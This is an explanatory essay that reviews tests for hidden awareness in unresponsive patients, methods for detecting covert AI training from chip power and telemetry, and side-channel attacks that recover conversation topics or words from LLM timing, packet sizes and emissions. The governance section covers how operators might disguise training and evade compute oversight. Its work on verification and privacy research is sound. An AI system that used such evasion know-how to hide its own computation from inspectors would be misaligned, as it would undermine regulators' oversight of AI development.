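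Repeating the instruction makes noise a less likely explanation. If random fluctuations would produce the expected rise in half of all 30-second periods, they would produce it in ten periods in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. This assumes that the periods are independent, which is not always true of brain signals.

Researchers can also check a patient's answers against what the family knows, whereas an investigator using a lie detector can seldom check a suspect's. If a patient correctly names several relatives, doctors have some reason to trust a later answer about pain, which they cannot check.

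The method even gives some evidence of intention, which coarse signals rarely do. An intention would guide behaviour in different circumstances, and the experimenter can test this by changing the instruction. A patient who switches from imagining tennis to imagining a walk through the house, and then rests when asked, is behaving like someone who intends to cooperate. But the scan shows little about the content of the thought. The experimenters infer tennis from their own instruction, and a patient who imagined swimming instead might produce much the same activity. Following instructions also doesn't show what a patient wants, such as whether they want to continue treatment.

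Inferring that patients are aware because they follow instructions is a further step. Doctors already make this inference at the bedside when they treat squeezing a hand on request as evidence of awareness. Imagining tennis on request is similar evidence, except that the patient responds with brain activity instead of a movement.

### How many patients respond

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 353 adults at six centres. The centres used fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG) or both. EEG records the brain's electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp. Tasks included imagining playing tennis and opening and closing a hand. Examiners who did not know the scan results also tested whether each patient visibly responded to commands.

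| Tests used | Patients with no visible response to commands | Patients with a visible response |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| All patients | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

Patients who respond to commands only on a brain scan or EEG have what researchers call cognitive motor dissociation. A quarter of the patients with no visible response to commands had it. The group tested included some who were minimally conscious and could, for example, follow a moving object with their eyes. Among the 140 diagnosed as comatose or vegetative, 28 (20 per cent) responded on a scan or EEG.

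The 25 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for all such patients. The centres recruited patients in different ways, and the share who responded ranged from 2 to 45 per cent across centres. The sample also included only those patients with long-standing injuries who had survived long enough and had good enough access to a research hospital.

fMRI and EEG rarely agreed about which patients were responding. Kappa, a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.02 to 0.04. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may have fluctuated between tests, or that the two methods detect different things. Injury may also affect the methods differently. According to *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool*, a review of a technique that measures blood oxygen with light, responses in blood flow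 can survive when damage degrades the electrical signal. But low agreement is also what one would expect if many of the results were wrong.

### Why a negative result shows little

More than 60 per cent of the patients who could visibly follow commands showed no response on fMRI or EEG. Even among healthy volunteers at the centres, up to 30 per cent showed none. The tasks are harder than squeezing a hand, because a patient has to remember the instruction and concentrate on it for several minutes. *From detection to decision* points out that patients also have to be awake enough and understand what they are being asked to do. An aware patient whose injury has damaged their understanding of language will fail. The researchers also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives, so they miss more genuine responses.

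Suppose a test detects 38 per cent of patients who can follow commands, the rate in the visibly responsive group, and wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of those who can't. A positive result then has a Bayes factor of 38 ÷ 5 = 7.6, and a negative one 62 ÷ 95, or about 0.65. If doctors initially put the chance that a patient can follow commands at 20 per cent, a positive result raises it to 66 per cent, but a negative result lowers it only to 14 per cent.

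### How often EEG finds a response that isn't there

The assumed false-positive rate of 5 per cent matters a great deal. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) measured this rate by running published analyses on EEG recordings from patients who had received no commands. They paired each recording with a made-up schedule of instructions, so any apparent response had to be false.

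Seven of the ten methods for detecting command-following found responses in 0 to 6.9 per cent of patients, but the other three found them in 13.8 to 23.3 per cent. The results were similar in 730 new patients. In people who were comatose after cardiac arrest, those same three methods found responses in 11.5 to 27.3 per cent. With a false-positive rate of 23 per cent, the Bayes factor for a positive result in the earlier example drops from 7.6 to about 1.7, so a positive result raises the chance that the patient can follow commands only from 20 to 29 per cent.

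Repeated testing makes a false finding of awareness more likely if one positive result is enough. Under one of the three methods, the share of patients with at least one false response rose from 14 per cent after a single run to 63 per cent after seven. Doctors have good reason to repeat tests on patients whose awareness comes and goes, but they need a stricter threshold when they do.

Another of the three methods, published by Andrew Goldfine and colleagues in 2011, treated several estimates from the same stretch of recording as independent, so it underestimated how much brain rhythms vary on their own. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, false responses in the new patients fell from 22.9 to 0.8 per cent. The corrected method still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining hand movements and resting. But when it compared imagined movements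 of the left hand with those of the right, it detected a difference in only 4.3 per cent of another group of stroke patients. The method can therefore show that a patient is doing something on request, but it is poor evidence of what they are imagining.

These results do not show that the patients in the original studies were unaware. Gorenshtein's group had to rebuild most of the methods from published descriptions, and independently written second versions of two of them gave quite different results. People who hear commands but cannot follow them may also have different brain activity from people who hear none. Still, Bodien and colleagues cite the 2011 paper for one of the EEG methods their centres used, so some of their positive results may be false. The 18 per cent response rate among patients tested only with fMRI does not depend on EEG, but nobody has checked the fMRI methods in the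 same way.

### From research to hospital care

*Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, a meta-analysis, estimates that about a third of unresponsive patients have hidden awareness. The share was lower in studies with stricter criteria and higher in studies with more EEG sessions per patient. Extra sessions may have caught patients at better moments, but they also created more chances for false positives. Patients who tested positive later improved more on a standard scale of responsiveness, which suggests that the tests detect something real. However, patients with milder injuries might both test positive more often and recover better.

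Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) describes an attempt to go beyond detecting awareness and help patients communicate. Jan Claassen's team played patients a beeping tone and asked them to change its pitch by trying to open and close their hands. A computer analysed their EEG and adjusted the tone as they tried. According to *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026), about one in three of 41 unresponsive patients controlled the tone within days of their injury, including every patient in whom a separate test had found cognitive motor dissociation. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the tone would reach its target by chance. The team hopes patients will eventually be able to tell doctors whether they are hungry or in pain.

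Specialists are also changing what they call the condition. *Consensus on covert awareness* surveyed 96 experts over two rounds, and the panel preferred "covert awareness" to terms such as cognitive motor dissociation. The new name is easier for families to understand, but doctors who use it are describing as fact something they have to infer from the test.

The American Academy of Neurology's *Practice Guideline Update Recommendations* (2018, reaffirmed in 2024) allows doctors to use scans or EEG when repeated bedside examinations leave doubt about a patient's awareness. European guidelines suggest considering these tests as part of a wider assessment. Both recommendations are weak. Britain's Royal College of Physicians wanted more research before hospitals used the tests routinely, and in 2026 the tests were still largely confined to research centres. The results can influence whether families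 and doctors continue life support. A false positive may prolong treatment because they wrongly believe the patient is aware, and a missed response may contribute to a decision to let an aware patient die.

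## Telling AI training from other computing by its power use

Doctors testing an unresponsive patient for awareness choose the task and know what response to look for. An inspector at a data centre usually can't choose what the chips run, and has to work out from outside whether they are training an AI model.

### Why regulators want to know

Some laws on advanced AI depend on how much computation went into training a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer must then assess the risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until the government revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that such rules rely on companies' own figures,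 and that none of the EU, the US or Britain has set up an independent technical check.

A treaty would make the problem harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how the United States and China might verify an agreement that limits the size of training runs, which they treat as a rough proxy for risk. The same chips could still legally run finished models, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

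Power use is attractive as evidence because it can be metered without access to the training data or the model's weights, which companies guard closely. This privacy depends on the instrument, since finer recordings of a machine's emissions can sometimes reveal text. Metering also takes very little computation, whereas figures in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggest that proving cryptographically that a language model ran correctly can take about 500,000 times as long as running it.

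In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use if a well-resourced government was trying to mislead inspectors. In April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, but researchers published one that June.

### The three phases of a training step

During the forward pass, the chip mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, which keeps its arithmetic units busy and its power high.

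In the backward pass, the chip works back through the model's layers. Each layer needs two large multiplications, one to find the corrections to its own weights and one to pass the error back to the layer before. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and the chip stays busy throughout.

Power drops during the weight update, or optimizer update. The chip fetches every weight and its correction from memory, does a little arithmetic and writes the new weight back, so its arithmetic units spend most of this phase waiting for data. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this low-power interval distinguishes training from other computing more than any other feature does.

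Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as serving it, because serving needs only the forward pass. But an inspector who doesn't know how many tokens a chip has processed can't use that ratio directly, and a busy serving chip can draw as much power as a training one. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) checked 286 ways of running finished models on one type of chip. In 101 of them, the amount of arithmetic per byte of data moved fell within the range typical of training. An inspector therefore has to look at how the signal changes over time.

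The changes are much larger when many chips train one model. Each chip processes part of the batch, and the chips must combine their corrections before any of them can start the next step, so they all compute and then all pause. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the power of an H100, a common data-centre chip, falls by about 80 per cent almost instantly during these pauses. A site drawing 35 megawatts while computing might fall to 7. Requests to a serving system arrive at irregular times, so the power of its chips should not rise and fall together in this way.

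### Close recordings of one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the cables supplying power to a single H200 chip. The coil picks up the magnetic field of the current and recorded it 10 million times a second. They made 930 recordings of five seconds each:

| Work on the chip | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Training 17 language models, in three ways | 510 |
| Running the same 17 models | 170 |
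| 25 other workloads, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle | 250 |

They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It first separated AI from other computing, then training from serving. It classified 97 per cent of recordings correctly, and none of the language models in those recordings had appeared in the data used to train it. Labelling every recording "training" would have been correct 55 per cent of the time.

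The coil cannot detect a steady current, and the software ignores the signal's overall strength, so a chip that simply draws a lot of power would not look like training. The software uses 30 measurements of rhythm, such as how often the current repeats a pattern and how much of its variation is fast or slow. The method also works with a slower instrument, since accuracy was still about 95 per cent with 38,000 readings a second.

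The comparison between training and serving was unusually well controlled, because both kinds of recording for each model used the same chip, the same length of text and the same number of texts at a time. The software therefore could not rely on differences in these to tell them apart. But this control also made the serving unrealistic. The models only read prompts, while generating replies takes up much of the time in real serving. Memory speed limits both reply generation and the weight update in training, so real serving might be harder to tell from training.

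Every training recording also contained at least one complete weight update. That was easy to arrange for models with 4 to 21 billion weights on one chip. With a larger model whose steps take longer, an inspector might need to record for more than five seconds to capture a complete update.

### Built-in counters on nine kinds of chip

Rahman and Tajdari used much coarser data. Once a second, they read nine measurements that chips from NVIDIA, the largest supplier, already record: power, temperature, two clock speeds, how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, and how much data was flowing in and out. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the chip.

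The dataset contained 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop's to the most powerful in data centres. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were serving, and 185 were other work such as mining cryptocurrency, rendering video or simulating physics. A random forest using 30 seconds of data at a time was 98.2 per cent accurate at telling whether a chip was training. It detected 98.9 per cent of training and misclassified 3.06 per cent of everything else as training.

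These results rely on the chip's own power readings, which the researchers partly checked with a plug-in meter on a desktop computer. Across 13 ordinary workloads, each extra watt in the chip's readings corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall.

A classifier trained on only one type of chip often did badly on another. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent when both were data-centre chips, but often fell below 50 per cent when the classifier was trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-centre one. A classifier trained on eight types scored between 99.8 and 100 per cent on the ninth. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a regulator with data from a variety of chips could use one classifier everywhere.

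That is reasonable for NVIDIA chips, but the researchers did not test chips made by Google, Amazon or Huawei. Many of the same programs also ran on several chip types, so a classifier tested on a new chip had often been trained on the same program running on another. When the researchers left one ordinary program at a time out of the training data, average accuracy was 97.6 per cent. Real data centres run a wider range of programs than the study tested, including systems that serve many users at once.

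In both studies, accuracy falls when operators deliberately disguise training as other work.

### What counts as training

Poldrack's doubts about "language" as a category for Broca's area also apply to "training" as a category for chip activity. "Training" is a legal and commercial category, and different kinds of training can affect a chip's power use very differently.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a classifier that learned only from power recordings of Llama, a family of language models, during training. It recognised the training of Qwen, another family, as similar. Training BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, was a borderline case. Training an image classifier and serving models were less similar. The classifier had learned to recognise the training of modern language models, so a regulator using it to detect all AI training would miss some.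 Gargiulo and Kulp's software also learned only from language models, while Rahman and Tajdari included image models.

Reinforcement learning is harder to tell from other computing. Developers use it to improve a model's reasoning by having the model attempt problems, scoring the attempts and adjusting the weights to favour the successful ones. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the same software that serves models to customers also generates these attempts. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generating the attempts took 91 per cent of the training time for a mathematics model and 84 per cent for a programming model, and more than 95 per cent when the models could write longer answers.

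A five-second recording of this kind of training would therefore usually show the chip generating text, as it does when serving users, with no backward pass or weight update. Neither of the two large studies lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training runs, so their accuracy figures may not apply to this method, which developers now use routinely.

### How often an alarm would be right

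Suppose an inspector uses Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on 10,000 chips, 100 of which are running AI training. The classifier detects about 99 of the 100, but it also wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of the other 9,900, or about 303 chips. So only about one in four of the 402 alarms is correct.

The alarm has a Bayes factor of 98.9 ÷ 3.06, or about 32. That is strong evidence by the usual convention, and far better than the 2.3 for language from activity in Broca's area. But it raises odds of 1 to 99 only to about 1 to 3. The result depends heavily on how common training is:

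| Share of chips that are training | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, more than half of the runs were training, and 97 per cent of alarms were correct. Training would make up a much smaller share of runs at a company whose main business is serving models.

The absence of an alarm is more informative. If 1 per cent of chips are training, only about 1 in 8,700 of the chips that raise no alarm will be training. An inspector could therefore use the classifier to rule out most of the chips and examine the remaining 402 by other means. A cloud company that did not want to accuse its customers wrongly could set a stricter threshold, but it would miss more training.

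Checking a chip twice would probably not solve the problem, because a program that set off a false alarm once would probably do so again. Rahman and Tajdari found that accuracy hardly improved when the classifier had two minutes of data rather than 15 seconds. This suggests that most errors come from particular programs that resemble training, not from passing noise, so the errors are probably not independent. If they were, two alarms in a row would have a Bayes factor of about 1,000, and a chip with two alarms would be 91 per cent likely to be training.

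Alarms on many connected chips at once would be more useful than an alarm on one, because large training runs use thousands of chips. The inspector would still have to consider whether a single program other than AI training was running on all of them.

### Measuring a whole data centre

An inspector may not be able to put a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, modelled what a single meter on a building's power supply could detect. They simulated training with a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), in which the chips compute and pause together about once a second and power falls by around 30 per cent during the pauses.

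A slow or overheated chip can hold up all the others, so the training steps vary in length over time and their rhythm is harder to detect. A test that looked for one fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of perfectly steady training runs, but only 23 per cent of those whose rhythm drifted moderately.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. Software divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second sections and works out how strong each frequency is in every section. It then looks for a path through the sections that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around:

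score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes of frequency) ÷ number of sections

Training produces a strong path that bends gradually. Serving varies at many frequencies, so no single path scores highly for long. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute periods, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. The meter has to take at least two readings a second to follow a rhythm that repeats about once a second.

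A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a data centre with no large training run would still set off about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore also multiplied together a measure of the evidence from each period and raised an alarm only when the product passed 1,000. This produced 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The calculation assumes that errors in different periods are independent, which may not be true in a real building.

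All these figures come from simulations. Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own model of serving and chose how strongly its power would fluctuate, without checking the model against measurements. Measurements from whole data centres are usually commercial secrets. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), which models the same swings to study their effect on the grid, also mentions the lack of real-world data. The 96 per cent result shows that the method could work if data centres behave like the model.

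There is some evidence that such rhythms reach the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review, describes a year of measurements by the US utility Dominion that included a cycle lasting about two and a half seconds. The review discusses the cycle as an example of how synchronised chips can make a data centre's demand swing. People had at first mistaken it for a grid stability problem, a reverse inference from a real signal to the wrong cause.

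An inspector could also mistake other work for training. Kimpson and colleagues say their method detects a regular schedule, which training is not alone in producing. Servers that only read prompts might have one, and so might a company testing a finished model on thousands of questions. A chip's own power controls can add a rhythm too, as the researchers found in their measurements. They suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each building, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments.

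### When nobody can trust the machine

Rahman and Tajdari's method assumes the chip's counters are genuine, but the operator controls the software that reads them. An external probe avoids this problem if inspectors can get into the building and protect their equipment. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for evidence that wouldn't depend on trusting the software or the chip.

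Their approach resembles the tests for awareness, because the inspector sets a task and watches the response. Here, the inspector sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. If the chip is also running a language model, both need the same circuits, so the answer arrives late. Different puzzles test different circuits. A puzzle made of large matrix multiplications slows down most when another program is using the circuits that perform most AI computation.

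Another test fills much of the chip's memory with random data, then requires a calculation that uses all of it at unpredictable times. On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of this data, the calculation took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had been moved to slower memory outside the chip. Running a very large language model forced some of the data out of the chip's memory and noticeably delayed the calculation.

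These tests can show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but not what kind of work is responsible. The competing language models in the experiments were answering requests, not training, so the results do not show whether training would cause a different delay. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the tests give wrong answers. The puzzles use extra power and slow legitimate work when they run continuously. The memory test uses little power but takes up space that the operator may need.

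### From power to the amount of computation

Legal thresholds depend on how much computation a training run uses, so detecting training is only part of the regulator's problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined whether the amount can be worked out from energy use. The basic relation is simple:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

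The overhead includes all the energy the chip uses whether or not it is calculating. The energy per operation is harder to account for because it varies. On an A100, an older data-centre chip, the researchers measured from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a 25-fold range. Most of this variation came from the number format, since more precise numbers take more energy to multiply. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a factor of almost two, partly because multiplying zeros switches fewer circuits.

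Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 80 are overhead. If an inspector knows nothing about the work, the other 220 watts could correspond to between 11 trillion and 280 trillion operations a second. Knowing that the chip uses 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, narrows the range to between 100 trillion and 200 trillion. If 10,000 such chips ran for 80 days, they would perform between about 0.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Even with perfect energy records, the inspector could not tell whether the total had crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

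Sokoloff's group had the same problem, because the brain might do more useful work without using more energy. Researchers can at least measure how much efficiency varies in chips.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared work could go undetected even if the inspector knew the number format of the declared work. They found that it was at least 41 per cent and at most 116 per cent of what the chip could do at full speed. It can exceed 100 per cent because chips perform some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind used to define full speed. The lower figure comes from real runs that used the same energy. The upper figure combines the least favourable measurements, which might never occur together.

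The upper figure could fall to about 6 per cent, but only if the inspector reran the declared work on trusted equipment and knew the original chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet check independently. The calculation also requires assumptions about the type of hidden work and the chip's overhead. The researchers conclude that power alone limits the amount of hidden computation "only weakly".

Energy records can still rule out some claims. The A100 drew 63 to 96 watts when idle, so a chip that stayed in that range for a month could not have done much computing. A company that said it had used 10,000 chips at full speed would have to show a matching electricity bill.

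### What the model is for

If a company trained the same model twice, once on chemistry textbooks and once on conversations with customers, using batches of the same size, both runs would repeat the same three phases with nearly the same amount of arithmetic in each. The values passing through the chip would differ, but probably by much less than in an experiment that compares ordinary numbers with zeros. None of these studies tried to identify the subject of the training data. Their classifiers learned from recordings with labels such as "training" and "serving", so they cannot distinguish training on chemistry from training on other subjects.

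The reason for the training is even harder to infer. A company might be preparing a product, testing whether a model can help make a weapon so that it can prevent this, or trying to build such a model for sale. The same training run could serve any of these purposes, so the power readings would barely change their relative odds (a Bayes factor of about 1). The company might also be allowed to train small models, in which case an alarm that correctly detected training would not indicate a violation.

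An inspector could learn more about the company's intentions from its plans and from people who worked on the model. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including those about how a company develops its models.

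## Recovering topics and text from a language model's timing and emissions

Someone who records the timing or emissions of a single conversation with a trained model can sometimes work out its subject, and in some experiments its words, without breaking any encryption. By contrast, a power meter that can detect training cannot show whether the training data concern chemistry.

This is surprising because most of a language model's work does not depend on what the text is about. A standard, or dense, model uses all its weights for every token, with roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. A model with 8 billion weights therefore does about 16 billion operations to produce the next token, whether that token is "cancer" or "carrot". This number rises somewhat as the conversation gets longer.

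Measurements of average power are consistent with this. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text, and found that each drew nearly the same average power whatever the image resolution. In *TokenPowerBench*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues studied how the energy used in serving depends on the model, the number of requests it handles together, the length of the prompt and the number format. These factors do not include the subject of the text. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read a GPU's power and temperature about seven times a second and identified the family of a language model 95 per cent of the time. They did not learn about the text the model was processing from these readings.

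### How content affects timing and power

Content can still leak, because the text affects how many tokens the model produces, how long each one is, which shortcuts the software can take and which numbers pass through the chip.

Token length is the easiest of these to observe. Most chatbots stream their replies, sending each token over the network as soon as the model has produced it. Encryption scrambles the letters but hardly changes the size of each message:

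size of encrypted message = size of text + a constant

An eavesdropper who subtracts the constant learns how many characters each token has. The reply "No, it is illegal" might arrive as tokens of 2, 1, 3, 3 and 8 characters, counting spaces. "OK. He is unhappy" would give the same five numbers, so the lengths do not determine the words. But few sensible replies share a sequence of several hundred lengths. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier work by Roy Weiss and colleagues, who used a language model to reconstruct plausible replies from token lengths. The total number of tokens can also be informative. A translation takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so the time it takes can reveal the language.

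Serving software also saves time by storing results. If two prompts begin with the same words, the intermediate results for those words are identical, so the software can reuse them. Some services also store finished replies and return one when a new question means much the same as an old one, such as a second request for a comedy film. Either way, the reply starts sooner, so a fast response is evidence that somebody has already sent a similar prompt. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, used response times to tell whether a system had reused a stored reply, and were right 81 per cent of the time after one attempt and 95 per cent after five. A fast response does not show who sent the earlier prompt, although an eavesdropper might guess if few people use the service.

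In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. Correct guesses speed up the reply, so predictable text such as stock phrases tends to arrive faster than unusual text. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprints the abstracts of two papers on such effects. In one, researchers used changes in speed to distinguish topics such as medical advice and programming help with more than 90 per cent precision. In the other, researchers were right more than 75 per cent of the time about which of 50 prompts a user had sent. When they made the model's wording more random, accuracy for one version of speculative decoding fell from 78 to 24 per cent, still well above the 2 per cent expected from guessing.

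Finally, the chip's power depends on the numbers it processes, since some values switch more circuits than others. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied equally sized grids of numbers and found that an A100 GPU's power varied by up to 67 per cent depending only on the values. Two ordinary sentences would probably differ much less than the most extreme of these grids, so detecting the difference requires a very detailed power recording.

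### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether the sizes and timing of packets (the units in which data cross a network) could reveal a conversation's topic. They used a language model to write 100 questions about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each question 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed in with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained software on 80 of the 100 questions and tested it on the other 20, so it could not succeed just by memorising the replies to particular questions.

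The paper's score measures how well the software finds the target conversations without flagging others. A perfect score is 100 per cent, and the paper gives about 50 per cent as the score for guessing. For 17 of the 28 language models, the best score was above 97 per cent. Most of this accuracy came from packet sizes. For Mistral Large, the same type of software scored 100 per cent with sizes alone and 64 per cent with timing alone.

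Some services put several tokens in each packet, which hides the length of each one:

| Model | Tokens per packet | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (from OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.0 | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% |

Larger packets were generally associated with lower scores, but Qwen and Nova were exceptions, so other features of these services must also affect the scores.

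McDonald and Bar Or projected how well an eavesdropper could detect a rare topic, assuming one conversation about money laundering for every 10,000 about other subjects. For 17 models, they calculated that the eavesdropper's software could find at least 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms, and for eight of these models it could find half. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post about the research, describes these figures as projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

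That caution deserves more weight than the headline figure. For four of the models, the projected share of correct alarms drops from 100 per cent straight to 10.5 per cent when the software has to find half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations, a fifth of those collected, would produce that drop. At that rate, the software would raise 4.3 false alarms in 10,000 conversations for every 0.5 correct alarms. The 100 per cent figure therefore probably means that the software raised no false alarms in a test of about this size.

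A test with 2,340 background conversations could easily miss a false-alarm rate as high as 1 in 780. At that rate, with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a detection rate of 0.5, there would be about 13 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, and only about 4 per cent of alarms would be correct. The Bayes factor would still be at least 0.5 × 780, or 390, which is very strong evidence by the usual convention but not enough to identify people reliably at that base rate.

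The choice of background questions also matters. The Quora questions covered subjects such as rainbows and programming courses. A question about whether tax evasion is a crime would probably get a reply much more like the target replies, and the experiment does not show how often the software would confuse such a reply with a target reply.

McDonald and Bar Or began warning the companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply, which disguises the length of the tokens. In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this lowered the score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. That may be right for rare topics, where even a few extra false alarms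 outnumber the correct ones. That judgement is less reassuring when the topic is common or an eavesdropper can combine many conversations from the same person.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) later tested a wider range of subjects in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They recorded 60,000 conversations with ten models that they ran themselves, using prompts from six categories, including summaries, programming and mathematics. From the replies alone, software chose the right category for unfamiliar prompts 67.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. It most often confused programming with mathematics, perhaps because both produce long answers in steps. With only ten prompts in each category, the test is weak evidence of how well the method would handle the variety of real conversations.

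Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks. They could identify which of ten kinds of task a team was doing about 85 per cent of the time. When they trained the software on teams organised in one way and tested it on teams organised in another, accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent, so the software had partly learned to recognise how the teams were organised.

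### Emissions from a Raspberry Pi

Running a model on one's own device keeps the conversation off the network, but the current flowing through the device still produces a weak magnetic field. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded this field near the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, while it ran a version of Llama with about a billion weights.

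They made 120,750 recordings of the model producing one of 50 words about health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". Software trained on some of the recordings identified the word in the others 97.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. Most of the information came from the last step in producing a token. In that step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its internal state, a list of 2,048 numbers, by a large grid of numbers. The step took about 22.5 milliseconds, and each recording contained more than 11 million readings of it. Chaudhuri's group, by comparison, took about seven readings a second.

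Choosing among 50 known words is much easier than reading arbitrary text. When the researchers tested other words, the software still had to choose one of the 50, and it often assigned high confidence to its guesses for medical words it had never encountered. An eavesdropper might correctly conclude that the conversation was about health but get the word wrong.

The researchers therefore tried to estimate the model's internal state from the recording, then used the model's published weights to find the most likely of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. This worked 94.3 per cent of the time for the 50 words in the training recordings. For 25 new words, an improved version put the correct token among its top 100 guesses 67 per cent of the time but almost never among its top five, so the emissions gave a good indication of the kind of word but rarely identified the word itself.

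The researchers also used these estimates of the internal state to reconstruct prompts, and the reconstruction contained the right keyword in 88.7 per cent of 1,024 tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every test prompt told the model to say "hello" followed by the keyword. Recovering the model's next word therefore also recovered the only part of the prompt that varied. With a real question, the first words of the answer may have little in common with the prompt.

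Conditions were also unusually favourable. The researchers fixed the processor's speed, used a signal from the device to line up the recordings, and needed hundreds of recordings of each word for training. They suggest ways to do without the fixed speed and the signal, but did not test them on an ordinary device in use. They also note that GPUs may be harder to read because they run faster and do many calculations at once.

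### Which experts a model uses

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a component called a router sends each token to only a few of the model's groups of weights, called experts. The choice of experts changes with the text, though the amount of arithmetic per token can stay the same.

Some experts respond to fairly specific material. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) labels one expert in a small model as responding to legal citations and journal abbreviations, and another to career development and workplace skills. Many others respond to punctuation or word fragments, so an expert does not usually specialize in a subject. *FastKernels* (2026) found that only 4 of a model's 16 busiest experts were the same for real requests as for random tokens. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that the number of tokens each expert receives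 depends on the data, so the choice of experts also affects how work spreads across a system.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested how much of the text could be recovered from a complete record of these choices. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 24 layers. In each layer, the router picks 4 of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 combinations. They estimated that the choices for one token carry at most 206 bits of information across all layers. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits, so the record could in principle identify every token, even though many of the choices are redundant.

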